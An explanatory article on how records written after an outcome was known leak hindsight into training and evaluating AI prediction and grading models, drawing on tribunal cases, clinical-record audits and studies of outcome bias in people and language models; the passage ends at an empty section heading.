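# Training AI judgment on records written after the outcome was known

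## What records written after the outcome contain, and where that enters training

Models that predict court rulings, flag sick patients or grade other models' decisions learn mostly from written records. Judges, clinicians and accident investigators usually finish those records after they know how the case ended. But the models have to work before the outcome is known, so that a claimant can learn the odds before the hearing and ward staff can get a warning before a patient deteriorates.

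*Decision time* is when someone has to make the judgment or prediction. A *pre-decision record* is a document, or a dated part of one, completed before anyone knew the outcome. *Hindsight content* is whatever a record reveals about the outcome beyond the information available at decision time. Researchers call it *leakage* when a model relies, in training or testing, on information it will not have in use. A model trained on finished records may learn to recognise or justify a known result without learning to judge from what people knew beforehand. How serious this is depends on what the records contain and which part of training they go into.

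### A wage claim before and after the hearing

*Mr A Abbas v RSA Leisure Ltd* (2026), an Employment Tribunals (Scotland) decision on a waiter's dispute with a restaurant in Dunblane, is an example of a record written after the outcome. The waiter's claim form of 9 December 2025 dealt mainly with his dismissal and unpaid holiday, but he added that he suspected his employer of regularly paying him less than the minimum wage. The hearing took place on 27 April 2026. In the published reasons, under the heading "Findings in fact", the judge recorded that the waiter "did not produce a log of the hours he worked" and that the restaurant had paid him the minimum wage for a 20-hour week. A reader knows from these findings, well before the legal analysis, that the wage claim failed.

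The claim depended on how many hours he worked. He received roughly £916 a month, which was above the minimum wage if he worked 20 hours a week but below it in three tax years if he worked 25, the figure he had given in a letter to the restaurant in September 2025. Neither side produced the daily sheets that would have settled the matter. The tribunal weighed the available evidence, decided on 20 hours, and recorded that figure in its findings as a plain fact, although his hours had still been an open question in December 2025.

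This is not improper, because tribunal judges have to identify the issues they decided and give their findings of fact on those issues. This judge noted that the findings covered only the essential facts for that purpose. On the holiday claim, which the waiter won, the same judge's findings support him instead. The judge found that the restaurant never told him he could take paid leave, had no system for requesting it and kept no leave records.

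### How a record carries its outcome

The outcome enters a record most obviously when the writer states it. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, a study of UK tribunal judgments, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) distinguish direct statements of the outcome, such as that a claim "succeeds", from indirect ones, such as that a party "failed to establish" an allegation. Deleting the final ruling does not reliably remove either kind. In Employment Tribunals (Scotland)'s *Mr R Logan v British Gas Trading Limited* (2026), one of the agreed issues was whether the company owed a dismissed employee £1,166.83 for 79 hours of untaken holiday. The tribunal settled this in its findings of fact, where it wrote that the company owed him no holiday pay and that he had offered "no cogent evidence" against the company's witness. In Employment Tribunals' case 6004811/2025 (2025),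 a locum doctor's contract claim, the judge gave the result directly above the heading "The facts" and began that section with the contract clause that decided the claim. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) classify "predicting" a verdict from the text of the judgment that announces it as leakage.

A record can also include information that arrived later, even if nobody wrote any of it with the outcome in mind. Hospital data are the usual example. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) define an information leak as information that is unintentionally present in training data but would be absent when clinicians apply the model. They describe a common way of building a dataset for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, in which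 developers take the record from admission to onset for patients who developed it and the whole stay for everyone else. Because the two groups' records are cut at different points, events typical of the days before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator, appear almost only in the group without sepsis. A model can then learn that weaning rules out sepsis, even though each entry in the chart is accurate.

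Lasko and colleagues also describe a leak that occurs before the official diagnosis. A doctor who suspects sepsis starts antibiotics, and the prescription reveals the diagnosis hours before anyone enters it in the chart. Removing only what was recorded after the diagnosis was entered would leave the prescription in the training data. The records have to be cut off at the time of the decision, when a warning would still have been useful.

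Selection and framing are harder to remove, because every sentence may be true and every fact may predate the decision. For example, the waiter already had no log of his hours in December 2025, but people filing a claim form don't list the documents they lack. The missing log became worth mentioning once the judge had found his evidence on hours insufficient. The choice of verb can also reflect what the writer concluded. The British Gas tribunal wrote that the employee "prevaricated" about whether he had received a contract, which is how someone describes a witness they have already decided not to believe.

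Whole documents are selected in this way too, so a collection of tribunals' written reasons is not a random sample of disputes. In Employment Tribunals' *Jeremy Proctor v Serious Waste Management Limited* (2025), the judge dismissed an unfair dismissal claim, gave reasons aloud, and advised the losing claimant to think carefully before asking for them in writing, since they contained adverse findings and might be published. The written reasons exist because the winning company asked for them, expecting further litigation.

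Records written before the decision would avoid most of this, but Watson and colleagues report that the claim and response forms remain largely inaccessible to researchers. The forms also have gaps. For example, the 25-hour figure was in the waiter's letter but not in his pleaded case.

### Where hindsight enters a model

A developer could use the waiter's judgment in several parts of training, and the damage would differ from one to the next.

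If the *input text* includes the findings of fact, the model can use the phrase "did not produce a log" to predict a loss. A live claim doesn't have that signal, because no findings have been written yet.

The judgment can also supply *reasoning to imitate*. Language models learn to reason partly by copying worked reasoning. A judge's deliberations look like good material for this and may well be an honest account of how the judge decided, but the judge wrote them already knowing the decision. In the locum doctor's case, the judge announced the decision on 2 May 2025 and signed the written reasons on 28 July. Reasoning is *post-hoc rationalization* when it serves only to support a conclusion already fixed and the author presents it as the route to that conclusion. Developers produce a machine version, called an *answer-conditioned trace*, when they show a model the correct answer and ask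 for the steps. A model that copies such text picks up a habit of arguing in which doubts resolve in the right direction. Unlike a giveaway phrase, this habit stays with the model in use.

The outcome can also enter training through the *label*, the answer against which the training program checks the model's output, and through *memory*. Employment Tribunals publish judgments in full online, where companies collect text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. A model that has read the judgment may know how the waiter's case ended even if a tester gives it only the claim form. Kapoor and colleagues cite an early example in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved most problems on the programming competition site Codeforces that predated its training cutoff but failed on later ones. In tests of forecasting, the resulting error is called *lookahead bias*. It raises a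 model's scores on past events without improving its forecasts of future ones.

The label differs from the other three because an outcome there is often what one wants. Suppose the input is the papers the waiter had in December 2025 and the label is the word "lost". The label records a later event, but the model never receives it as evidence; the training program uses it only to correct the model's guess. Across many claims with similar papers, some succeed and some fail, and under the usual scoring rules the guess with the smallest average error is the share that succeeded, which is the probability a claimant wants to know. If the input also contained "lost", the model would only need to copy it. Watson and colleagues kept the input and label separate in their test set. A human expert with the full judgment supplied the labels, and the models received short summaries of the facts and claims,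 although those summaries also came from judgments.

An outcome is a sound label for the question "what will happen?" but a noisy one for "was this a good decision?", because a careful decision can end badly and a reckless one can end well. When the label is instead a grade from a person who knows the result, hindsight enters through two biases that psychologists have measured in people. *Hindsight bias* is seeing an event as more predictable once one knows it happened. *Outcome bias* is grading decisions made on the same information differently because their results differed.

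### The formal statement

Write I for the information available at decision time, Y for the outcome and D for the record. In use, the model needs p(Y|I), the probability of the outcome given what people knew at the time. Training on finished records teaches it p(Y|D). The hindsight content of the record is

H(Y|I) − H(Y|I,D)

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the outcome, in bits. A fair coin has one bit of it and a certainty has none. The first term is the uncertainty of someone who knows everything available at decision time. The second is what remains when that person reads the record as well. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when the record adds nothing about the outcome.

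How much hindsight a judgment contains depends on what I includes. The testimony belongs in I for a judge at the end of a hearing but not for the waiter in December, so the same judgment has more hindsight content for a model that advises claimants than for one that assists judges. The judge's choice among old facts also matters. If it depends on the result, it is informative even to a reader who knew all the facts.

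The answer to a well-posed mathematics problem follows from the question, so H(Y|I) is zero and the solution has no hindsight content by this measure, however hard the problem is. The solution still spares a model the work of finding it, but entropy does not measure that work.

### One hundred claims

Suppose that claimants won 50 of 100 claims. The facts known beforehand favoured the claimant in 30 of the 50 won claims and 20 of the 50 lost ones, so they pointed to the right result 60% of the time. Favourable facts were therefore 1.5 times as common in won claims as in lost ones (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), and unfavourable facts were likewise 1.5 times as common in lost claims. The judges used a giveaway phrase, such as "failed to prove", in 40 of the 50 lost claims and in none of the won ones. Suppose also that, among lost claims, the phrase was equally common whether the facts were favourable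 or unfavourable.

| What the record contains | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase, facts favour the claimant | 0 | 16 |
| Phrase, facts favour the employer | 0 | 24 |
| No phrase, facts favour the claimant | 30 | 4 |
| No phrase, facts favour the employer | 20 | 6 |

The best classifier for these records predicts a loss wherever the phrase appears, and is right all 40 times. Of the 60 records without the phrase, 50 are won claims and 10 are lost, so the odds of a win are 5 to 1. Unfavourable facts divide those odds by 1.5, leaving 3.3 to 1, which still favours a win. The classifier therefore predicts a win for every record without the phrase, whatever the facts, and gets 50 of the 60 right, for an overall score of 90%.

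A law centre then runs the classifier on files from before the hearing. None of them contains the phrase, because no judge has written anything yet, so its absence is not evidence of either outcome. The classifier still treats the absence as strong evidence of a win, as it was in the training records, and predicts a win every time. It scores 50%, while a model that had learned from the facts alone would score 60%. It is also badly overconfident. For a claimant with unfavourable facts, it predicts a 77% chance of winning when the true figure is 40%.

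Ordinary testing would not catch this, because test records set aside from the same collection also contain the phrase. The classifier would score 90% on them and the model that used only the facts would score 60%, so anyone choosing by test score would pick the worse model.

The facts alone leave 0.97 bits of uncertainty per claim. Adding the phrase reduces this to 0.38 bits, so the hindsight content is about 0.59 bits. The facts alone had removed only 0.03 bits.

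The independence assumption is doubtful, since judges presumably write "failed to prove" more often where the evidence was thin. The odds and the bits depend on it, but the scores of 90% and 50% do not. However the 40 phrases fall among the lost claims, only 10 lost claims lack one, fewer than the 20 won claims with unfavourable facts. A win therefore stays the best guess for claims without the phrase, whether the facts are favourable or unfavourable. If the facts had a likelihood ratio above 5, meaning that they alone predicted the outcome correctly more than 83% of the time, unfavourable facts would make a loss the better guess, and the classifier would have to use them.

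### Reward models and the two kinds of supervision

The classifier in the example predicts results, but developers also train models to evaluate. A *reward model* learns to score outputs. Developers use its scores to pick the best of several answers or to train another model by reinforcing outputs that score well. A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final result.

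The training data for these models come from two kinds of judgment. In *outcome supervision*, the only signal is the final result, such as whether the answer was right, the program ran or the claimant won. In *process supervision*, a person or another model judges the steps taken. Outcome supervision takes little effort where results are easy to check, but it rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. Process supervision can distinguish the two, provided that whoever judges the steps does not infer their quality from the result.

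A model advising the waiter in December 2025 might read his bank payments, estimate that he worked about 25 hours a week, compare his hourly rate with the legal minimum, and put his chances on the wage claim at 60%. Under outcome supervision, that estimate gets a poor mark because he lost. This does no harm if the training set holds many such claims, since the marks average out to the true odds. Under process supervision, a grader marks each step. A grader who has read the judgment knows that the tribunal settled on 20 hours, and will be tempted to mark the 25-hour step as a plain error. In December it was a contested estimate, supported by the waiter's own letter, and the employer's time sheets were missing.

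The judgment is *privileged information*, available to the grader in training but not to the model in use. It can mislead the grader, but it also contains useful evidence. It mentions a December 2023 letter in which a director of the company gave the waiter's weekly hours as 20. The waiter had received that letter and had not disputed it. A model advising him should have asked about paperwork of that kind, and a grader with only the claim form might never have known that the letter existed.

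## Experiments on evaluators who are told the outcome

A grader who has read the judgment in the waiter's case knows more than one who has not, and may also be less fair. Researchers cannot separate these two effects using real cases, because a judgment contains new facts as well as the result. Psychologists avoid this problem by writing the case themselves. They give every participant the same account of a decision, vary only the result, and compare the ratings. With random assignment and enough participants, a gap between the groups can be attributed to the result.

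### What the result does to people's ratings

Baruch Fischhoff published the first evidence in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about a war in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four endings had been, given the facts in the passage. People who read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average. People whose passage ended with a British victory put it at 57%. Other groups read that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in stalemate, and they also gave a higher probability to the ending they had read.

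Fischhoff also asked people who knew an ending to guess how likely it had seemed to others who did not know it. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports that they still guessed too high. The ending also affected which facts in the passage they rated as relevant. This second result matters for written records because a judge or doctor who picks out the relevant facts after the event will tend to pick different ones than they would have before it, even without intending to slant the record.

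Later research has continued to support hindsight bias. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a psychology review that found more than 800 published articles on it, and lists demonstrations across age groups and cultures. But Fischhoff measured how likely an event seemed, whereas a grader has to judge whether someone decided well. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey designed their experiments to study that judgment. They fixed the probabilities in the text so that a change in rating could not come from a change in perceived odds.

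In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead with it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

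The effect was uneven. For a physician who ordered a worthless test before treating a foot infection, the ratings were almost the same after a cure (1.15) as after a failure (1.20). In 46% of the individual comparisons, the student gave both versions the same rating. The design probably explains some of this, because every student saw both versions of each case, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

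Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, removed that problem in a preregistered replication, with the plan fixed in advance. They recruited 692 people online and compared separate groups. Ratings of decisions that succeeded and decisions that failed differed by 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count when evaluating a decision, ratings differed by 0.64 standard deviations, although that estimate is rough (the 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08).

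### When a bad result is evidence of a bad decision

One objection is that people are right to look at results, since something is probably wrong with a surgeon whose patients keep dying. Baron and Hershey accepted this, and to work out when it applies, they divided information into three classes. *Actor information* is what only the decision maker knew at the time, *judge information* is what only the evaluator knows later (here, the result), and *joint information* is what both know.

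An evaluator can sometimes infer from a result what the actor knew. Suppose a reviewer is judging a surgeon's decision to operate but hasn't seen the scans the surgeon used. The scans may have implied a 5% or a 30% risk of death, and the reviewer considers the two equally likely, so the average risk is 17.5%. If the patient dies, the 30% risk becomes six times as likely as the 5% risk, and the reviewer's estimate of the risk the surgeon accepted rises to about 26%. If the patient survives, it falls to about 16%. Marking the surgeon down after a death is reasonable here, because the death is evidence of what the scans showed.

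If the reviewer has the scans and everyone agrees the risk was 8%, a death does not change that figure. Baron and Hershey designed their cases this way and told the students that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. A student might still have suspected that a physician knew more than the text disclosed, but the bias also appeared, at 0.48 points, in the cases where the patient made the decision.

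Results can also legitimately be used to learn the odds for future decisions, if those odds aren't already known. For example, drawing cards from an unknown deck helps someone estimate how many are red, which they would already know for an ordinary deck. Learning the odds takes a series of similar decisions. The outcome labels on many wage claims can average out to the true odds, but one lost claim is little evidence about the quality of one piece of advice. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines AI agents that write themselves lessons after a chance failure. These agents risk basing a general rule on a single result.

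The philosopher Brian Hedden took the objection further in *Hindsight Bias Is Not a Bias* (2019). People can have all the evidence and still be unsure how strongly it supports one result. Evidence usually points towards the truth, so learning what happened is some reason to think the evidence favoured that result all along. This argument is hard to answer for Fischhoff's passage on the Gurkha war, because nobody could say what probability the passage supported. It is much weaker for a case that states the risk as 8%, and outcome bias appears there too.

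### Jurors, judges and doctors

Courts ask a version of the same question when they decide whether someone took reasonable care. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) based an experiment on a real flood in Buffalo, New York, where drifting ships and ice had jammed against a bridge that nobody raised in time. Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes the design. One group watched a slide show of a city hearing on whether to pay for bridge operators over the winter. Two other groups watched a trial set after the flood, with nearly the same arguments and the same expert testimony. Of those who watched the hearing, 24% said the city should hire the operators, while 56.9% of those who watched the trial said it should have done so.

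This gap is harder to interpret than Baron and Hershey's for two reasons. First, the experts reported how often the river had reached dangerous levels over several decades but gave no percentage, so Hedden's argument applies, though it should explain little of the gap. If the river had flooded in 3 of 60 winters, one more flood would move the estimate from 5% to 6.6%. An update that small could produce the gap only if a great many people had been almost evenly torn between hiring and not hiring. Second, the groups had different jobs. One was planning a budget and the others were deciding on liability, and people may apply a different standard when someone has suffered a loss and wants compensation.

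It is less clear whether professional judges do better. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave a criminal negligence case to 84 German judges with one to eight years of trial experience, and told only some of them the outcome. Palo Alto University's summary, *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, reports that judges who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and therefore found negligence more often. The two groups did not differ when asked whether harm of some general kind was foreseeable. The researchers suspected that this question was too vague, since judges who knew the outcome would have had that particular harm in mind, while the others had to guess what the question meant.

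Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, ran two studies with 1,729 participants in total. They asked legal professionals to assess a company director's conduct. Those who knew that the company had gone bankrupt rated the director's actions more harshly and the bankruptcy as more foreseeable than those who didn't. The paper also cites contrary results. In one earlier study, judges deciding whether police had grounds for a search managed to ignore what the search had turned up. In another, judges showed less hindsight bias than mock jurors. A meta-analysis found no difference between experts and non-experts. Judges may resist the bias best where the law gives them a practised rule for ignoring the result, as it does for searches, but these studies were not designed to show that.

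The best-known experiment in medicine is by Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991). They took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. They then asked 112 anaesthetists whether the care had been appropriate. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The reviewers were judging care in their own specialty, from the sort of summary that expert witnesses read.

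Some of that shift may be legitimate, because a case summary leaves out much of what the anaesthetist saw, and a permanent injury could be a clue to a lapse that nobody wrote down. But training a model on such ratings would still teach it to judge the quality of care partly by the severity of the injury, which it would not know when making a decision.

Short test cases may understate hindsight bias. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* found both outcome and hindsight bias when doctors judged short cases in retrospect. The paper suggests that a full file could make hindsight bias worse, because a reviewer who knows about the bad outcome can search it for confirmation, such as an unusual ECG that pointed to nothing specific during the visit. If that is right, a longer record reduces the need to guess what the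 actor knew but gives a biased reader more details to treat as confirmation.

### Language models as evaluators

Almost any of these experiments can be run on a language model by pasting in the text. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023), Almeida, Nunes and colleagues repeated eight studies of moral and legal judgment on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. One tested for hindsight bias in judgments of legal responsibility, and the effect was larger in the models than in people. More generally, they found that models tend to exaggerate human effects.

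They attribute part of the exaggeration to reduced variance. Researchers usually report an effect as the gap between two groups divided by the spread within them. Repeated runs of one model vary much less than ratings from different people, so the same gap in rating points produces a larger standardised effect. The raw gap matters more to a developer, but the low variance is also a problem, because averaging over a thousand runs of one model doesn't reduce a bias that all the runs share.

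In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, using 200 management scenarios. They found each bias in at least some of the models. This establishes that hindsight bias was not peculiar to one company's training, though most of those models are now obsolete.

Clinical timelines are closer to the records that developers train on. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that Matsuura and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments of clinical timelines and found that the judgments shifted depending on the outcome, in a pattern consistent with hindsight.

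The most detailed experiment with recent models varies the results of *other* cases rather than the one being judged. Companies increasingly show a model similar past cases when it decides a request. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* whether the decisions recorded in those cases sway the model even when a written policy is supposed to determine the answer. They chose 65 refund, warranty and claim requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Next to each request they placed three near-copies with a few facts changed, and marked all three as approved or all three as denied.

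One request was for an Airbnb refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved it in three of six tries when shown no past cases, and in none of six when shown three weaker complaints marked as denied. When the researchers changed the marks to "approved" and nothing else, DeepSeek approved the request in all six tries, explaining that hot water was an advertised amenity that did not function. The explanation didn't mention the past cases, so a reader would take it for a straightforward application of the policy.

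The table shows how many percentage points the approval rate changes when the marks change from denied to approved. In the first column, the decision on a near-copy often depends on a different rule from the decision on the request itself. In the second column, the near-copies differ only on the rule that makes the request a close call.

| Model | Near-copies on various rules | Near-copies on the deciding rule |
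|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9 |

For Opus and Terra, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Sol moved slightly away from the marks in the second column. So the smallest Claude and GPT models followed recorded decisions, but the biggest did not. Past cases could still change Sol's decisions, even though the requests may have been easy for it. Yao and colleagues picked requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, and Sol alone matched the consensus of human annotators 95% of the time. With the marks removed, Sol approved the request less often after seeing near-copies with strong facts than after seeing near-copies with weak facts, by 27 points in one set and 41 in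 the other. All six Claude and GPT models showed this contrast effect, so removing the decisions from past cases does not make the cases neutral.

Following the marks isn't always a mistake. If a company once refunded a weaker complaint, that is some evidence of how generously it interprets its own policy, which is actor information in Baron and Hershey's sense. DeepSeek behaved partly as this account predicts. Near-copies of a different request under the same policy had a much smaller effect of about 6 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. But following the marks becomes a problem when the records are wrong. When Yao and colleagues built a searchable store of past cases and flipped every recorded decision in it, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 25 points towards the flipped decisions. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

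These results don't settle whether newer models have less hindsight bias, because the tasks differed. Almeida and colleagues' models judged a decision whose result they knew, whereas Yao and colleagues' models applied a policy while seeing other people's results. To tell whether any difference in their results comes from newer models or from the change of task, someone would have to run the same hindsight test on several generations of one model family. Within the newest families, small and large models differ so much that a result for one is weak evidence about another. Developers often choose the smaller ones for grading because grading takes so many calls.

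### Warnings, and judging before the reveal

The simplest remedy is to warn the evaluator, but this does very little for people. Kamin and Rachlinski's third group watched the same trial as the second, but at the end the judge cautioned them about judging an event they knew had happened. In the third group, 56% found the city liable, compared with 57.7% in the second. In the 2023 replication, even participants who already believed that outcomes shouldn't count showed the bias. Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that people produce hindsight bias by reasoning hard about causes, so telling them to think more carefully may not help. In their reading of earlier work, it does help to make people work out how the same facts could have led to a different result, but nobody had tried this on judges deciding criminal negligence.

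Warnings work somewhat better on language models. Yao and colleagues told DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria, which reduced the effect of the marks from 39 points to 22. A more direct instruction not to rely on recorded decisions at all only reduced it to 29. In a separate test on invented policies, the effect was about 38 points when the model wrote out its reasoning first, compared with 55 when it didn't.

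Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested a related case, in which a model grades a text and can see an earlier grade. They drew the earlier grades at random, always below the pass mark, so the grades carried no information about the text. Seven of eight models gave lower scores when shown an earlier grade. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores dropped by 0.7 points on a five-point scale and GPT-4.1's by 0.4, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed. The researchers tried a warning and step-by-step reasoning on numerical scores in only one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the total effect. The prompt with the earlier grade also described the text as a revision and numbered the attempt, so the grade itself may not account for the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that hindsight could spread between graders, because a grader who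 doesn't know how a case ended could be influenced by seeing the score of one who does.

Blinding avoids all this, because reviewers have nothing to ignore. Every experiment that includes a group not told the outcome has tested it. The people at Kamin and Rachlinski's city hearing were blinded reviewers, and the gap between their judgments and the jurors' is roughly the effect of blinding. Blinding only removes errors that come from knowing the outcome, so a blinded reviewer can still be careless or wrong.

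Forensic scientists can use *sequential unmasking* when an evaluator will eventually need the sensitive information. A DNA analyst interprets the sample from the crime scene and writes down the conclusions before seeing the suspect's profile. The evidence for this practice comes mainly from research showing how much context affects analysts' conclusions. Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) gave a DNA mixture from a rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded. Only one of the 17 agreed, while twelve excluded the suspect and four called the sample inconclusive. This wasn't a randomised comparison, and analysts disagree about difficult mixtures anyway, so context may not explain all of the difference.

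It is harder to withhold the outcome in court. American scholars have proposed splitting trials so that a jury decides on negligence before it hears about the harm. Oeberst and Goeckenjan think this is impossible in Germany, where negligence requires that the defendant caused a foreseeable harm, so the judge has to know what the harm was. They suggest withholding the outcome from the expert witness instead. In a malpractice case, the expert would receive only the information the doctor had at the time.

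Having evaluators commit to a rating before they learn the result is a compromise, and there is some accidental evidence that it works. Baron and Hershey's students often repeated their earlier rating of a case even though the result had changed, and they showed less bias than participants in the replication, who had no earlier rating to repeat. People seem to stick to a rating once they have written it down. But the students' first rating was already contaminated, because they knew one result when they gave it. A blind first rating would be a better anchor. The two studies also differed in too many other ways for the comparison to be more than suggestive.

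In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 medical cases, most of them real hospital admissions, one stage at a time and asked AI systems what to do at each stage. Annotators scored the decisions in time order, seeing only the evidence available at each point. In a second audit, of how the systems responded to corrections, the annotators locked in their scores before they saw the correction. But everyone, including the AI judge, knew the final diagnosis from the start. The researchers disclosed it because it exposes risks that the people treating the patient missed. Evaluators who know the answer can still miss errors, as teacher models do when they can see the solution to a problem and check a student's steps. To limit hindsight, the researchers gave the AI judge four rules, one of which was not to penalise a system for missing the diagnosis before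 the evidence supported it.

The judge called 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the physicians' reference ratings. The physicians also knew the diagnosis, so the gap could just as easily come from a different idea of what counts as harm as from hindsight. Without a group that didn't know the diagnosis, we can't tell how much hindsight still affected either figure, or whether the four rules had any effect.

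A comparison group that isn't told the outcome is easy to create with an AI judge. A developer can run the judge once without the outcome and again with it. The first score is the one to use when assessing whether the decision was reasonable at the time. If the second score is lower, a person can check whether the judge found a real oversight or was only influenced by the outcome. Jurors can't forget an outcome they have been told, but a fresh run of a model has no information about it unless the case was in the training data. Oeberst and Goeckenjan noted the same limit for human experts, who can't give a blind opinion on a case that has been widely reported.

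## Audits of models built on clinical records and court judgments

Unlike psychologists, who tell evaluators the outcome on purpose, developers of prediction models usually reveal it to their models by accident. Auditors look for this mistake by reading published papers and checking whether each input existed when the model was supposed to make its prediction. Most of the models they have examined are fairly simple classifiers, but anyone who builds training cases for a language model from the same hospital databases and court archives faces this problem too.

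### Billing codes finalised after discharge

After a patient leaves an American hospital, trained coders read the signed notes and assign standard diagnostic codes to the stay, largely for billing. Staff may enter or revise some codes during the stay, but the list becomes final only after discharge. A model meant to warn ward staff that a patient may die can't use the final list, because it doesn't exist until the patient has gone home or died.

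Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how well a model would appear to predict deaths in hospital if it used only diagnostic codes. Their data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of emergency and intensive care patients at one Boston hospital, and covered 422,534 admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death. The researchers trained three common types of classifier on the codes, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs, and tested them on patients left out of the training data.

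They scored the models by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The three models scored 0.976, 0.973 and 0.971. Among 1,000 admissions with 20 deaths, there are 19,600 pairs of one death and one survivor, and a model scoring 0.976 would rank all but about 470 correctly. Published models trained on the same data had scored lower, even though they used many more kinds of input.

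The most influential codes explain the models' high scores. In the simplest model, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by 113 and one for palliative care by 98. A brain death code is close to a record of the outcome. The other two models relied heavily on codes for palliative care, acute respiratory failure and do-not-resuscitate status. One model also relied considerably on a code for superficial injury to the cornea, which has little bearing on survival. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code may reflect how worried the staff were.

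Some of the 0.976 comes from information that staff could have had at admission. Doctors often know about diabetes or high blood pressure from earlier visits, and a broken leg is obvious on arrival. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on only the codes that staff could have known at admission, so their result doesn't show how much of the score comes from leakage. It does show that a model can score extremely well on this task while relying on codes that are recorded too late to be useful.

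They then checked how often published models use such codes. In November 2024 they searched for studies using MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, sorted them by citations per year, and read down the list until they had 100 that built a prediction model. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome during the same hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnostic codes from that stay as inputs. The documentation for both databases warns against this.

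The search favoured influential papers, so the mistake isn't confined to obscure ones. But the count covers only what went into the models. A study that used just the codes for chronic diseases would count the same as one that used the code for brain death. Nobody retrained the 37 models without the codes, so we don't know how far their scores would fall, and some might hardly change. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that leakage is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, where outsiders can't check the inputs, but acknowledge they have no evidence for this.

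### Why the dates in a record can mislead

Keeping only the codes flagged "present on admission" does not fully solve this problem, because the flag describes the patient's condition on arrival, while a model can use only what staff had recorded by then. The US agency that runs Medicare instructs coders to assign the flag after they have assigned the codes. If a patient arrives with unexplained abdominal pain and doctors diagnose appendicitis the next day, a coder may correctly mark the appendicitis as present on admission.

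Ordinary timestamps can cause the same error. A blood test may carry the time a nurse took the sample, although the result came back two hours later. A progress note may carry the time of the ward round, although the doctor wrote it that afternoon. If a developer sorts the record by these times, the model receives information earlier in the sequence than the staff did.

Ramadan and colleagues recommend using *storage time*, the time when an entry reached the hospital's record system. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working model gets its data. A new laboratory result or a scheduled task triggers a request for a prediction. The software then queries the hospital's databases, prepares the data in the same way as during training, and passes them to the model. The query can return only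 what the databases hold at that moment. Filtering old records by storage time reproduces this limit, so the model trains on roughly what it would have received on the day.

This still fails if someone later overwrites an entry. MIMIC holds only the final set of codes, with no log of earlier versions, so a researcher can't tell which codes were listed on the second day of a stay. Even codes from previous admissions need checking, since hospitals may edit them during disputes with insurers. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to first decide when the prediction will be made, then ask clinicians and database staff when each input actually becomes available, and publish a short statement of the answers. The statement would also make an audit much easier, because readers would not have to infer the timing from a list of variables.

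### Models that count days which haven't happened yet

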